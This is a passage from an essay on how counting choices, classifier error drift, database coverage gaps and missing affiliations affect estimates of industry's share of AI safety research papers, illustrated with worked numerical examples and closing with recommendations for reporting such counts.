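Even without any errors, the industry share of these papers can be anywhere from 0% to 83%, depending on the choices made. The intern's classification alone can move the first-author share from 10% to 20%, or from 17% to 33% under the narrow definition. A choice can also matter under one rule but not another. Crediting the fellows to their mentor's company adds 7.5 points to the fractional share but nothing to the any-author share, because P5 already counts as a company paper through the mentor.

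How much of the gap between two counts is due to each choice depends on the order in which the choices are changed. Suppose one count gives 83% (narrow definition, all sources, any-author rule) and another gives 8% (broad definition, conferences only, fractional counting). Changing the rule first lowers 83% to 37.5%, so the rule seems to account for 46 of the 75 points. Changing the sources and definition first lowers 83% to 50% and then to 33%, which leaves only 25 points for the rule. The same problem affects the gap between the one-third share in Strauss and colleagues' data and the 3% in ETO's. Dividing that gap properly would require recounting both sets of papers under every combination of choices.

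Industry's share can rise, fall or stay the same over the same period, depending on the rule used. Suppose researchers publish fifteen papers the next year, ten like those above and five more like P5. The any-author share rises from 60% to 73%, the first-author share falls from 10% to 7%, and the fractional share stays at 25%. Growing fellowship programmes could have this effect on real counts if company researchers mentor more papers without leading more.

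### Constant bias and drifting bias

A biased count can still show the direction of a trend if the bias stays the same, though it may get the level and the size of the change wrong. If a sorting tool finds half of the company papers and 80% of the university papers every year, a true rise in industry's share from 20% to 30% appears as a rise from 14% to 21%.

A bias that changes over time can create a false trend. Suppose the true industry share stays at 30% and the tool always finds 80% of university papers, but its recall for company papers falls from 90% to 60%. The measured share then falls from 33% to 24%. The same fall in recall can also hide a real trend, making a true rise from 30% to 39% look like a flat line at 33%. The problem would be hard to detect from the tool's overall recall, which falls only from 83% to 74% when the true share stays at 30%.

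OpenAlex has already produced a false trend this way, for a country rather than a sector. In its June 2024 data, China's output of papers labelled as English grew until it roughly matched that of the United States in 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found only steady growth in two commercial databases. To explain the difference, they first checked whether OpenAlex had placed foreign institutions in China. In OpenAlex, 301 Chinese institutions had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, and the 50 largest of these really were in China.

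The cause was a single source, the Chinese national database CNKI. From 2003 to 2011, OpenAlex took around 60% to 70% of its Chinese papers from CNKI, and by 2016 it took almost none. Without the CNKI papers, the rise and fall disappeared. Anyone tracking industry's share could run the same test by recalculating the trend from sources that cover the whole period. The test seems especially important for counts that include company websites, where a new blog can add dozens of items in a year.

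Some drift in database coverage is too small to matter. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) found, in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, that OpenAlex had 4.9% fewer links between papers and institutions than Scopus, a commercial database, in 2020 and 8.2% fewer in 2024, across 200 German institutions. Even if every missing link belonged to a university, a true industry share of 30% would appear as 31.5% in 2020 and 32.7% in 2024 (derived).

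### Where drift comes from

New vocabulary would distort a sector trend if companies and universities adopted the terms at different times. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a classifier may make more errors on terms that appeared after its training. Keyword searches can also miss older work. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field on LessWrong, reports that agent foundations, the study of idealised agents, barely shows up in a keyword search of arXiv before 2024, although the research goes back more than a decade.

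A database can also cover newer papers more completely than older ones. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that its database certainly lacks some papers, especially from 2020 and 2021. Part of any rise in the number of papers in that database would therefore come from better coverage, but the industry share would be wrong only if the gaps affected one sector more than the other.

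A change in the mix of topics can change industry's share even if every paper is sorted correctly. In the LessWrong history, a search for papers on learning from human feedback and related methods found 25 for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025, a 71-fold rise (derived). A separate count of all safety papers rose only elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813 (derived). Suppose companies write half of the human-feedback papers and a fifth of the rest. If human feedback grew from 10% to 40% of the field, industry's share would rise from 23% to 32%, even though its share of each group stayed the same.

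Company mergers mostly affect counts that use a fixed list of names. When Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, a list that included DeepMind but not Google would have gained the Brain team's papers, even though industry as a whole gained no researchers. A large company might also buy a start-up that ROR doesn't list, and the start-up's researchers would then begin to name an organisation that the database recognises. Databases don't always agree on which units belong to a parent organisation. When Lovakov and Sterligov examined some of the largest discrepancies in their data, such disagreements explained about a tenth of the links that Scopus had and OpenAlex lacked.

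Companies are also publishing less, which lowers industry's share of papers without necessarily lowering its share of research. A change in what a company publicises can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke suggests that safety's share of Anthropic's posts may have fallen because people working on capabilities had more to announce, while safety's share of the company's research stayed the same.

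Missing affiliations can also bias the start and end of a trend in opposite directions. Among the arXiv papers with unknown affiliations that Maganur and Kejriwal checked by hand, 30% had a company author in 2021 and 38% in 2025. For papers with known affiliations, the figures were 38% and 35% (all derived). If those small samples are representative, leaving out papers with unknown affiliations overstated industry's share in 2021 and understated it in 2025, making a flat trend look like a decline.

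### Three trends in AI research

Studies of AI research in general show that it can be hard to tell whether companies are becoming more or less involved. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 52,328 empirical papers from five leading AI conferences. The share with a company author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but noticeably lower than at its peak between 2018 and 2021. Yamauchi and Katsurai, whose data end in 2023, found that joint papers between companies and academic institutions had become more common since 2017 or 2018 at two of those conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that the share of papers with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, but cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean a smaller industry presence.

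The first two results may be compatible. Counting joint papers instead of all company papers probably explains little of the difference, since joint papers make up 87% of the company papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's data (derived). Timing could explain more, because a share that rose from 2017 to 2020 and then fell slightly would fit both results. Trends at the other three conferences may also have differed.

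Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows percentages. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could easily have published more papers while their share fell.

They used a language model to read the affiliations and checked its output by hand on 160 papers drawn at random from all years. It scored above 90% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But a random sample of that size would contain about three papers from 2014 and 34 from 2024 (derived), far too few to show whether the model's accuracy had changed. A large change seems unlikely in a task as simple as identifying whether an author names a company, but this check can't rule it out.

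### Safety organisations in the conference census

The conference census gives a trend in safety research that is easier to test. Among the safety papers whose full text its compilers could retrieve, the share with links to a tracked safety organisation or funder fell from 56% (5 of 9) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. The tracked bodies include companies, nonprofits, fellowship programmes and grant-makers, so this is not an industry share, but the same kinds of drift could affect it.

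Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate in 2019 had also been 16%, the probability of finding five or more linked papers out of nine would be less than 1%. But nine papers are a poor baseline, since the true rate could have been from about 27% to 81% (both derived).

The census's totals provide a better one. About 600 papers had links over the whole period, which leaves about 450 for 2019 to 2025, or 34% of the papers from those years (derived). The fall from 34% to 16% is based on hundreds of papers at each end.

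Some of that fall could still come from measurement drift. Open Philanthropy, which appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the linked papers, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A search for only the old name could have missed up to a fifth of the linked papers from 2026. The compilers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and they couldn't retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers.

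Suppose that in 2026 the search missed a fifth of the linked papers because of the new name and a tenth of the rest for other reasons, that all 45 missing papers had links, and that earlier years had none of these errors. The 2026 share would then be 25% (derived), still well below 34%. The growth of fellowship programmes probably raised the measured share, because the census counted them even if they appeared only in the acknowledgements. The fall is therefore probably real, though much smaller than a comparison with 2019 suggests.

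It is less clear what this means. Papers without links increased from 4 to 804, and some of them may be on subjects that have become ordinary machine learning. The LessWrong history describes learning from human feedback as "dissolved into mainstream ML" because it became standard practice. If a third of the 804 were routine papers of this kind and a stricter definition excluded them, the linked share in 2026 would be 22% instead of 16% (derived).

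### What a count should report

The simplest improvement is to report results under several rules. Strauss and colleagues give both unadjusted and fractional totals, and the census ranks organisations both by papers led and by papers with any affiliated author. A report on the ten invented papers could state that companies had an author on 60%, supplied 25% of the authorship and led 10%, and give the corresponding figures for the narrow definition. A report on a trend should include all six figures for every year, since they may change in different ways.

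It should also give error rates for each sector. Standard methods can correct a total for a tool's mistakes, but *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) notes that one common method assumes the same error rates in every group. The example below shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a corpus has 4,000 company papers and 16,000 university papers, and a tool marks 10% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers as safety research. That makes 400 and 960 papers, or an industry share of 29%. Readers then check a random sample from each sector and find that the tool's figure is two percentage points too low for companies and half a point too high for universities. The corrected totals are 480 and 880, and the share is 35%. A single correction for the whole corpus would have left the share at 29%, because the tool missed 80 company papers and overcounted university papers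 by the same number.

Measuring a trend also requires checking the classifier's errors at different times. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a study of political posts, corrected its classifier separately for each political camp but used the same hand-labelled posts to correct every month. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the classifier's errors stayed the same throughout. A count of alignment papers would need new hand-labelled samples from at least the first and last years, with enough papers from each sector to compare the sectors.

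Finally, a count should give the share of papers with missing affiliations for each year, and the range of industry shares possible given those gaps. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, 32% of papers had no known affiliation in 2021, and 37% in 2025. Depending on who wrote those papers, the share with a company author was between 26% and 58% in 2021 and between 22% and 59% in 2025 (all derived). These ranges are too wide to show any trend, so the conclusion depends on the hand-checked samples, and readers need to know how large those samples were.

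The date of the data also matters, because databases fill in missing information later. In December 2025, Jahn looked up 500 Elsevier articles that had lacked affiliations in OpenAlex's new version and found that about a quarter now had them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, a public file that marks which works are about AI safety, changes every month. To compare 2020 with 2026, researchers should count both years from the same dated copy of the data, rather than use a figure published years earlier for 2020.
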